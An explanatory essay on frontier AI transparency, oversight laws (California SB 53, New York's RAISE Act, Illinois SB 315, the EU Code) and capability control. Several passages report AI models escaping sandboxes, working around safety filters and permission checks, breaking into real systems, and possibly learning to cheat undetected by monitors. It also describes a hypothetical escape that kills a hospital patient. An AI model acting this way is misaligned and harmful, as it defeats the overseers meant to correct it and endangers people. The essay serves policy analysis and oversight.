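# Informing the public about advanced AI and controlling what it can do

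## What outsiders would need to know, and what control means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of data, that can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Laws that single out such models usually identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. A few companies build most of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the West and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. These companies test their own models, use them internally and have wide discretion over what they publish. Researchers, officials and the companies disagree about how much of this the public should be able to see, and whether anyone outside should have the power to check or limit it.

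### From training run to release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, divides the making of a model into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model with further examples and rewards for desirable outputs, and developers typically alternate between refining and testing until they are satisfied. System integration adds the parts around the model, such as a chat window, web access and content filters. Deployment puts the system into use, and the last stage is monitoring and updates. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which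 is one reason so few organisations do it.

Knowledge of the model spreads outward slowly along this path. During pre-training, only the company's staff know much about it. If the company rents its chips, the provider may notice a very large job running, but that reveals little about what the model has learned. Testing starts before training ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests on several snapshots taken during training, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house but also brought in outside evaluators, including METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Their findings informed the decision to launch. Such evaluators learn things weeks or months before the public does, if the public learns them at all.

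Deployment can mean internal deployment or release. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it, and it can begin without outsiders knowing the model exists. Release makes the model available to others. Most customers send it requests over the internet and see only its answers, but if a model is open-weight, they can download its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and run it themselves.

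Most documents also appear at release. A system card accompanies a new model and reports its tests and safeguards. Anthropic also periodically publishes a risk report, which covers all its models and argues from evidence how dangerous they are. The report published in August 2026 described the situation as of July 15, so even a new risk report can describe the situation as it was weeks earlier.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

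A model's capabilities, propensities and safeguards are easy to confuse. In software security, for example, a model may have the capability to find flaws that an attacker could use, with or without a propensity to exploit them when left to act on its own. Its developer may also have added a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with an attack.

All three exist in current products. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners so that the software industry would have time to prepare, as the programmer Willison reported that day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Two months later it released Claude Fable 5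 for general use, with filters that passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that this arrangement continues. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and stronger safeguards on the Fable version allow the company to offer it to everyone.

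Since Fable 5.1, the filter has let any user ask the model to look for flaws in source code, because defenders need that as much as attackers do. A newcomer might expect the filter to block such requests. Outsiders therefore learn rather little from hearing that "the model has cyber safeguards" unless they also know which requests the safeguards stop.

Evidence of propensity concerns what a model does unprompted. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. While monitoring internal use, the company also found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, apparently to finish the user's task. These findings could be alarming or trivial depending on what the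 model is able to do, so outsiders need evidence of both propensity and capability.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. The two also need different mathematical models. In the standard model of a capability test, the chance of success rises as ability exceeds the difficulty of the question, so more ability is always better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes a model for propensities in which each task has a lower bound *b*<sub>l</sub> and an upper bound *b*<sub>u</sub>. A system whose tendency is θ should succeed when *b*<sub>l</sub> ≤ θ ≤ *b*<sub>u</sub>, provided that nothing else prevents it. For example, a financial adviser can fail by being too cautious or too reckless, and measuring their skill with numbers won't show which. In the paper's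 experiments, differences in propensity led systems with similar capabilities to perform differently, in predictable ways.

Rule-makers have so far focused on capability. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires large developers to describe how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies define risk tiers by capability and may also include propensities, meaning what a model tends to do.

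A capability is also hard to observe, because it means what a model can do when someone tries competently to get it to do it. This effort is called elicitation, and it includes the wording of requests, the tools the model receives and any extra training. A model that refuses to answer gets the same score as one that can't answer. Refusals lowered scores in Anthropic's tests on biological weapons, so the company took several of its results from the helpful-only version. Any score is best read as a minimum, because better elicitation might raise it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve companies, seven of which stated an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities when testing.

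### Three things that go by the name of transparency

Companies and their critics often talk past each other about transparency because the word covers at least three kinds of publication.

A company can publish policies such as safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's framework, for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. A published policy lets outsiders hold the company to its word, but it contains no information about any particular model.

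When a company publishes a test result, readers learn something about the model, but they have to trust that the tasks were good and the marking was sound. For example, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks relevant to that threshold, where it regards anything above 0.80 as notable. Anthropic itself doubts some of its tests. It plans to drop one on evading the screening of DNA orders because it is increasingly unsure that the scores reflect whether the designs would work.

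The most demanding of the three is evidence transparency, in which a company publishes enough for outsiders to reach their own conclusions. In an academic example, Romero and colleagues released their scoring guides, the test questions and the instructions that generated them. They also reported how often a second AI model, rating each question blind, recovered the intended answer range. It matched the range exactly on 30.5% of questions and came within one level at both ends on 83.2%. A sceptic who thinks this is too loose can go through the questions to see why.

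That standard is much harder to meet when the subject is dangerous. When Anthropic asked chemistry experts to rate how much help Mythos 5.1 gave toward a catastrophic weapon, two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it zero out of four. To its credit, Anthropic published the disagreement. Outsiders would need to read the conversations themselves to settle it, but those are too dangerous to publish.

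It therefore matters who receives the information. A developer can disclose it to the public, or confidentially to a named recipient, such as a government or an examiner, who agrees not to pass it on. A confidential recipient can see dangerous details, trade secrets and the unfiltered model, but everyone else must then rely on the recipient's competence and honesty. Confidential disclosure can also come first, with public disclosure later. METR compares this to how security researchers handle a newly found software flaw. Responsible disclosure does not require them to announce the flaw as soon as they find it. Usually, the finder warns the software's maintainers first and goes public after the flaw is fixed.

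*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It treats publication rules as a starting point and recommends combining them with whistleblower protections, legal protection for outside evaluators and ways to verify companies' safety claims independently, an approach it calls "trust but verify".

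### Oversight and capability control

Information alone does not change a model. Oversight also requires that someone outside the development team, such as the company's board, a contracted auditor or a regulator, has the power to examine the developer's work, question it and have it corrected. A journalist who has read a system card lacks that power. A regulator with legal powers but no technical staff may be no better placed to oversee the developer.

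An older literature discusses what the overseer might want to correct. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two ways of keeping a very advanced AI from causing disaster: capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes the system's goals. *Superintelligence 13*, part of a reading guide to the book, lists the main methods of capability control. Boxing restricts the system's contact with the world. Stunting limits its faculties or the information it receives. Tripwires test it without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses a boundary. Incentive methods make cooperation advantageous to the system, though they don't quite fit the category because they leave its abilities unchanged. *Motivation selection method*, an encyclopedia entry, gives direct specification of goals as one example.

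Bostrom saw weaknesses in the first approach. A boxed system must still interact with people to be useful, and a strong one might infer a lot from very little information. According to a 2014 summary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom held that either kind of control must be in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because it may be impossible to constrain afterwards. The reading guide adds the objection that limiting one system mostly gains time, because a less careful developer can build another without limits. It also says that a limited system might be useful enough to help people reach a safer position.

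Ordinary safety work now mixes motivation selection and capability control. Anthropic's post-training is motivation selection, because it is meant to give the model the values in a document the company calls a constitution. The filter that intercepts a request before the model answers is capability control. The thresholds in safety frameworks resemble tripwires, but crossing one usually leads to stronger protection and only sometimes to a halt. Bostrom used the term "capability control" with a concern for what an AI might do by itself, but it now also covers which people can use an AI's abilities, and for what.

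Such limits can apply at four points. The earliest is training, where developers can remove dangerous material from the data or stop altogether. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies. Limits matter especially here because training is hard to undo. METR observes that once the weights exist, somebody may steal them even if the company never uses the model again. The second point is internal use, where a company can restrict which employees and automated agents work with a model and monitor what they do. METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. At release, a company can hold a model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and nine of the twelve policies contain conditions for doing so. The last point is access. The Fable and Mythos pair, for example, has filters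 for the public and looser settings for organisations that pass a check. A developer that releases a model's weights openly largely gives up control over access, since it can neither recall the copies nor supervise their use.

### Why the two aims meet and collide

Informing the public and limiting capabilities are connected because nobody can limit a capability they don't know about. A threshold has no effect if the tests miss the capability, and a regulator cannot restrict an internal model it has never heard of. METR also argues from consent. Companies that develop models in secret expose the public to risks such as theft and misuse without its knowledge, and people who know what is coming can prepare. For instance, people who know that AI can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene have reason to distrust a convincing photograph.

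The same information also reaches rivals and attackers. The announcement of Mythos Preview warned software makers to act quickly, but it also revealed to everyone else that a capable model could find serious flaws. A detailed account of how a company achieved a high score may help a competitor repeat the result with fewer precautions. METR argues for more openness but concedes that transparency sometimes conflicts with security and that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection.

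Limits can also keep the public from learning what a model can do. A researcher who asks Fable a difficult hacking question may get the older model's answer, and so learn something about the filter but almost nothing about Fable itself. The better the safeguard works, the less ordinary users can discover about what it blocks. Only people with special access can measure that, and the company usually decides who gets it.

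There are five positions on these problems. Supporters of publication laws would require companies to publish their safety policies, test results and reports of serious incidents. Others favour independent investigators, who would gather their own evidence and publish it along with their methods. A third group wants governments to examine the models and to receive in confidence any information too sensitive to publish. Supporters of limits on capabilities believe that no amount of information is enough, and that some capabilities should not be built or should not be generally available. Advocates of few or no new duties disagree with all four groups, and expect existing law and companies' own incentives to deal with most of the problems with less burden than new rules.

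## The case for making companies publish

The campaign for publication laws grew out of a failed attempt to pass a stricter law. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut a model down promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The same month, he asked three scholars to recommend another approach, which led to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy of June 2025. The report endorsed no particular bill, but its "trust but verify" approach shaped Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Newsom signed in September 2025. Only a few state bills had addressed potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), SB 53 was the first of them to become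 law.

### The argument from uncertainty

The argument starts from doubt that legislators can write good technical rules now. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argues that methods for testing models go out of date within months, so rigid government standards would soon require the wrong tests, and agreeing on better ones could take anything from months to years. John Bailey reached a similar view from a different political direction in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Early mistakes may also last. Bommasani and colleagues use the history of the internet to show how early choices about a technology can constrain policy long afterwards.

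Waiting for better knowledge is also dangerous, because some harms from powerful AI could be irreversible, and a government that acts only on harms it has already seen would act too late to prevent those. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want policymakers to count simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence too. More evidence was available by November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, notes that models had by then found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that responds too early may entrench ineffective policies, and one that delays may leave society exposed.

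On this view, the solution is to get more evidence quickly, and the companies hold most of it. They have run the tests and employ many of the people who can interpret them. SB 53 therefore lets each company design its own way of managing risk, requires it to disclose that design and some of the results, and gives state bodies a role in checking them. Bommasani and colleagues call measures of this kind "evidence-generating policy", because the first thing they produce is information for future lawmakers. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, similarly describes SB 53 as a structured beginning on which later regulation can build.

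One reason to compel companies that already publish a good deal is that they may not always do so. In August, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their models broke into real computer systems, Fortune (2026) credited both companies for coming forward but pointed out that nothing guarantees they will do so next time. California legislators had found a related problem a year earlier. The major developers had made safety frameworks an industry custom, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

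If the aim were only to educate legislators, confidential filings might work as well as publication. Supporters argue that publication also lets customers compare companies, puts pressure on competitors to match good practice, and lets outside researchers spot what an official has missed. Anthropic wants the public to be able to tell responsible developers from irresponsible ones.

Anthropic has reasons to ask for a publication law even though the law would regulate it. The law would require little change from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework and system cards, and would hold less forthcoming rivals to the same practice. OpenAI has come to a similar position. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) welcomed the laws of California, New York and Illinois on OpenAI's behalf as steps toward a common national baseline. People also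 move between the groups that advise on, regulate and build AI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report and helped write the Carnegie one, has since joined Anthropic. Michael Chen, who also helped write the Carnegie report, now works at the state office that receives companies' reports under SB 53.

### What California requires

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its text, reproduced in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), imposes the following duties.

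**Who is covered.** A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company whose model passes the computing threshold therefore has some duties but does not have to publish a safety framework.

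The law deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover biased hiring software or chatbots that give bad medical advice, however much harm they do in total.

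A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework covering ten topics. The topics include the developer's capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

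Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it makes a new or substantially modified model available to others. Most of the report is basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model handles, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this is enough, so companies that already publish thorough system cards have little to change, but they are now required to keep publishing them.

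A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The public does not see these summaries, and the requirement also has gaps.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers also may not misstate how well they follow their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A company may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe the kind of material it removed and explain why.

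**Incident reports.** A developer that discovers a critical safety incident must report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It covers loss of control over a model, and theft of or tampering with its weights, only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

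Under California's AI law, developers may not silence or punish covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In court, an employee need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this restriction to late amendments. An engineer who finds a problem while doing other work has to rely on California's older, more general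 whistleblower statute.

**Penalties.** Only the Attorney General can sue, and only large developers can be fined under the publication and reporting rules. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could face such a fine, one with revenue just above $500 million.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) was originally stricter than California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes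 a memorandum in which she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended version, signed on March 27, 2026, closely follows California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that it covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a company cannot avoid it by having its headquarters elsewhere.

New York kept some provisions that go further than California's. Companies must describe their safety measures "in detail", while California's SB 53 requires them to describe only their approach, and they must report incidents within 72 hours. New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, can make rules as well as enforce them. Companies must also file disclosures with the state, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

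Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. It was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors may still not be independent enough.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same two thresholds | Audit duty falls on large frontier developers |
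| Documents | Public framework and release report; confidential summaries of internal-use risk | Public framework "in detail" and release report; disclosure statement filed with the state | Safety framework and transparency duties modelled on the other two laws |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Required |
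| Audits and fines | No required audit; up to $1 million per violation | No required audit; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |

Lawyers differ on how large New York's fines can be. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a flat cap of $1 million per violation, without the higher figure for repeat offences.

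The consultancy KPMG (2026) expects that the three laws could become a de facto national standard, since a company is unlikely to write separate safety frameworks for California and New York. It also warns that the federal government may challenge or override state AI laws. SB 53 already gives way to federal law where the two conflict, and it lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own. Agreement on the broad outline can also hide disputes over detail. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and foreign rules up to June 2026, finds continuing disagreement about definitions and scope, and observes that such differences, though they look small, have often delayed legislation.

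### What Europe keeps between companies and officials

The European Union asks for much of the same information but directs most of it to a regulator. Its AI Act, a binding law, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to have systemic risk. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta declined. Companies that don't sign must still show by other means that they comply with the Act.

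Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a company gives its full safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Normally, it must also give the office a model report by the time it puts a model on the European market. The report describes the risks the company found, the tests it ran and its reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. The company also reports serious incidents to the office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

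The public gets much less. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive details. The AI Act separately requires a public summary of training material, and SB 53 does not. European officials may therefore know more about a model than Californian officials do, but a European citizen relying on the Code alone may know less than someone who reads the release report SB 53 requires.

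The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### One release and one incident

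Suppose a large developer that has signed the European Code releases a new model everywhere on March 1, 2027, when all three state laws are in force. By that day, its website must include its framework and the release report, with summaries of its catastrophic-risk tests. The AI Office should have the longer model report, and New York's Department of Financial Services should have the company's disclosure statement.

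On April 1 the company learns that the model, while running an automated task for a customer, escaped its operators' control and shut down a hospital's computers, causing a patient's death. The danger has passed, so the 24-hour rules don't apply. Among the states, New York has the earliest deadline, April 4. The company must report to California's Office of Emergency Services by April 16, giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use. Illinois also requires a report. The European Code allows ten days after a death, until April 11, but only two days if the failure seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. A hospital network might well count as critical infrastructure.

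These laws mostly require companies to report incidents to officials in confidence, and none requires them to tell the public. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law because releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response. Officials may share a report with the legislature, the governor or other agencies. From 2027 the office must also publish an annual summary, but with the incidents anonymised and combined. New York's annual reports begin in 2028. A reader in California might learn months later that a frontier model had been involved in a death, without learning which model or who made it.

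LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws require a report but do not say what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must preserve. If a routine deletion removes the logs of the model's actions, the authorities may never establish whether the fault was in the model, the customer's setup or the company's safeguards.

A small change to the story removes most of the duties. Suppose the model broke into the hospital's network and copied some files, but nobody was harmed and the damage was slight. Under SB 53's wording, this is probably not a critical safety incident unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. Yet such events have occurred. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Near misses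 like these are arguably the most useful evidence a legislator could have, because they happen before a disaster, and California's definition seems likely to exclude many of them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues seem aware of the problem, since they want California to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

### The company writes its own standard

The main objection is that a company covered by SB 53 writes the standard the state will judge it by. It sets the thresholds, chooses the tests that show whether a model has crossed them, and decides what to do if one has. The law specifies which topics a framework must cover, but a company could address each one weakly and still comply.

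Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) added that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep even the promises they choose to make. The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". In a 2026 paper on federal policy, the group wrote that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its safety commitments over the previous two years, and that no law anywhere required those commitments to be adequate.

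SB 53 does not prevent such retreats. A company can still raise a threshold or drop a test if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law may even discourage strong commitments, because the state can fine a company for breaking its framework. The companies that commit to the most expose themselves to the most liability, so a cautious lawyer will prefer a vague promise to a precise one.

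Defenders reply that a published promise is worth much more once a law backs it. Under SB 53, a company that ignores its own framework risks a penalty, where previously it risked little beyond embarrassment. A large developer also risks a penalty if it misleads the public about its compliance. When Anthropic proposed a rule similar to this second one, it argued that if lying about compliance is illegal, an employee who exposes the lie is reporting a violation that existing whistleblower laws recognise. Anthropic also argued that legal duties would stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models become more powerful, which is when outsiders will need them most. And a company that lowers its standards must at least do so publicly, so critics can compare the old text with the new.

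This answers the worry about silent backsliding fairly well. It does less to answer the worry that the promises were weak to begin with, which defenders rely on later laws to fix. They can point to New York, which demanded more detail and faster reports than California, and Illinois, which added audits, both within a year of SB 53. California has since moved toward verification too. Moses lists one new law that creates a voluntary scheme of state-approved verifiers and another that creates a mandatory registry for AI auditors, although neither requires developers to be audited. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up that work and to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification and broader incident reporting.

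Legislators have loosened these bills as well as tightened them. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, before passing SB 53 legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and took away the Attorney General's power to adjust its definitions. New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases, the one provision that would have set a standard the companies did not write themselves.

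The other difficulty is timing, since the case for publishing first depends on lawmakers reading what companies publish and acting on it before it is out of date. California's bills usually take effect the following January, the criteria for its voluntary verifiers are due in May 2027, and the registry of auditors opens in 2029. That is slow if testing methods go out of date as fast as Anthropic believes. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step" and want California to prepare for the possibility that AI systems will fully automate AI research, in which case the evidence could go out of date even faster.

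## The case for public evidence from independent investigators

Loss of control is the danger that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they have built. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that much of the evidence about this danger doesn't exist yet, whereas supporters of publication laws assume that companies already hold most of the evidence about their models and only need to share it. Cotra, who works at METR but gives only her own views in the essay, wants outside investigators to study the companies, produce the missing evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

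### Why auditing would come too early

Cotra wrote the essay in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had acted against their developers' wishes. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, to improve safety. Some researchers and company leaders wanted the whole industry to slow down. People then asked who would check that companies kept such promises, and many proposed outside auditors. Cotra considers auditing valuable but thinks these proposals get the order of steps wrong.

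Auditors need definite standards to check against, such as the accounting rules used in a financial audit. The science of AI loss of control is too young to have produced comparable standards. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an increasingly powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but training may have only taught the model to do well on those benchmarks. Forecasting is also hard, because nobody can say with confidence whether AI systems will start to speed up their own improvement, which could lead to far more dangerous models within months.

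Cotra finds the companies' own claims too general to confirm or refute, and she says that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about loss of control. An auditor could therefore approve every claim a company has made and still miss the main danger.

Cotra does want rules eventually, and she expects that keeping the risk acceptably low will probably require technical standards enforced on every company and in every country that builds these systems. But people can't sensibly negotiate standards until they have a shared understanding of how large the risk is now, what each company does about it and how well those measures work. Investigators can help build that understanding by working as scientists do, forming hypotheses about what might be going wrong inside a company and looking for many kinds of evidence for or against them. Readers would still have to trust the investigators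 not to lie, but they could read the evidence and judge the hard scientific questions for themselves.

### What published evidence would make possible

Cotra expects published evidence to bring three benefits, one of which is helping companies learn from each other's safety work. A developer that wants to copy a rival's safety method needs enough detail to rebuild it and test it on its own models. Competitors face legal and social obstacles to sharing such details privately, and past attempts to arrange this have been very difficult. Cotra often talks to company researchers who study other developers' system cards and risk reports for help with practical problems such as monitoring, but those documents usually lack the detail that would make them more useful.

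Public evidence would help scientists outside the industry, who currently know too little to take a full part in debates about standards. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they gain much less than company employees do from moving quickly, so Cotra expects their participation to change how standards balance safety against speed. Painter (2026), METR's president, argued in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers also need "reliable, factual information" about what people have observed AI systems do.

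Published evidence would also let people judge the investigators. If an evaluator visits a company and publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell whether the work was thorough. When an evaluator explains its evidence and methods, other scientists can criticize the work, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. METR should face this scrutiny too. It accepts no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, but it depends on companies for access and uses computing credits that some of them provide.

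Cotra concedes that investigators will never be able to publish everything, because they have limited time and companies will want to protect their intellectual property. Her example is METR's August 2026 report on how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The report has an appendix on methods but leaves out the investigators' prompts and code. Even so, she believes a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as she can.

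In most sciences, someone who doubts a result can run the experiment again. When the experiment involves an unreleased model and a company's private records, outsiders can check the reasoning but must take the observations on trust, unless the company gives a second investigator the same access.

Trade secrets are a particular obstacle to companies learning from each other. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. Companies may be more willing to share monitoring methods, which probably give away less than facts about how fast their research is going.

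### What METR wants to find out

METR has asked more of AI companies as they have started to use their models more internally. In January 2025, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued mainly that testing a model before release is not enough to manage its risks. It also asked companies to improve their monitoring and to publish their policies on when to build larger models and how to manage the risks of internal use. In June 2025, METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, which listed the information METR thought would make those risks visible to outsiders. In October 2026, METR went further with a three-part proposal to work with developers to produce new evidence about their internal AI development and share it with the public.

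The part on alignment covers incidents inside the company and whether training is hiding evidence of worse behaviour. Suppose a company's monitors catch a model cheating, the company trains the model further, and reports of cheating fall by half. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to cheat in ways the monitors don't notice. Either change would reduce reports, so an investigator would have to look at the training itself and search for misbehaviour that the company's usual tests miss.

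The part on control covers whether the agents a company uses internally could do serious harm undetected. Investigators can study this without first working out the agents' goals. If the monitoring is strong enough, even an agent trying to cause such harm should fail.

Finally, METR wants to know how much automating AI research is speeding up capability growth inside the company. This affects how long the other findings remain useful, because a reassuring report on control may describe agents much weaker than those the company uses a few months later.

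This kind of investigation therefore has to be quick. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot, covered the four weeks to March 16 and came out in May. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the research institute GovAI, recommends that evaluators work inside companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. It also recommends clear procedures for raising urgent concerns.

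METR begins its published assessments by describing their limits. The Anthropic assessment states that the company could remove non-public information, and METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing information. Readers can then tell which conclusions they can't check, though they still don't see the evidence.

### Testing one claim

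A company's claim that "our monitoring catches misbehaviour" is very hard to refute, because every incident the monitoring catches seems to support it and an incident it misses may leave no record. A version worth testing would have to state which agents the company monitors, what counts as misbehaviour, how often the monitoring catches it and whether a person can respond before any damage occurs. It would also have to cover agents that try to hide what they are doing.

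If the sentence appears in the company's safety framework, the company has made a promise, which California may enforce under SB 53. The promise doesn't show how well the monitoring works.

An outside auditor might examine a company's monitoring and declare it adequate. The value of that verdict depends on what the auditor saw and on what "adequate" means, for which there is no agreed standard. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Such a review can find errors in a company's argument but is unlikely to uncover an incident the company missed or left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

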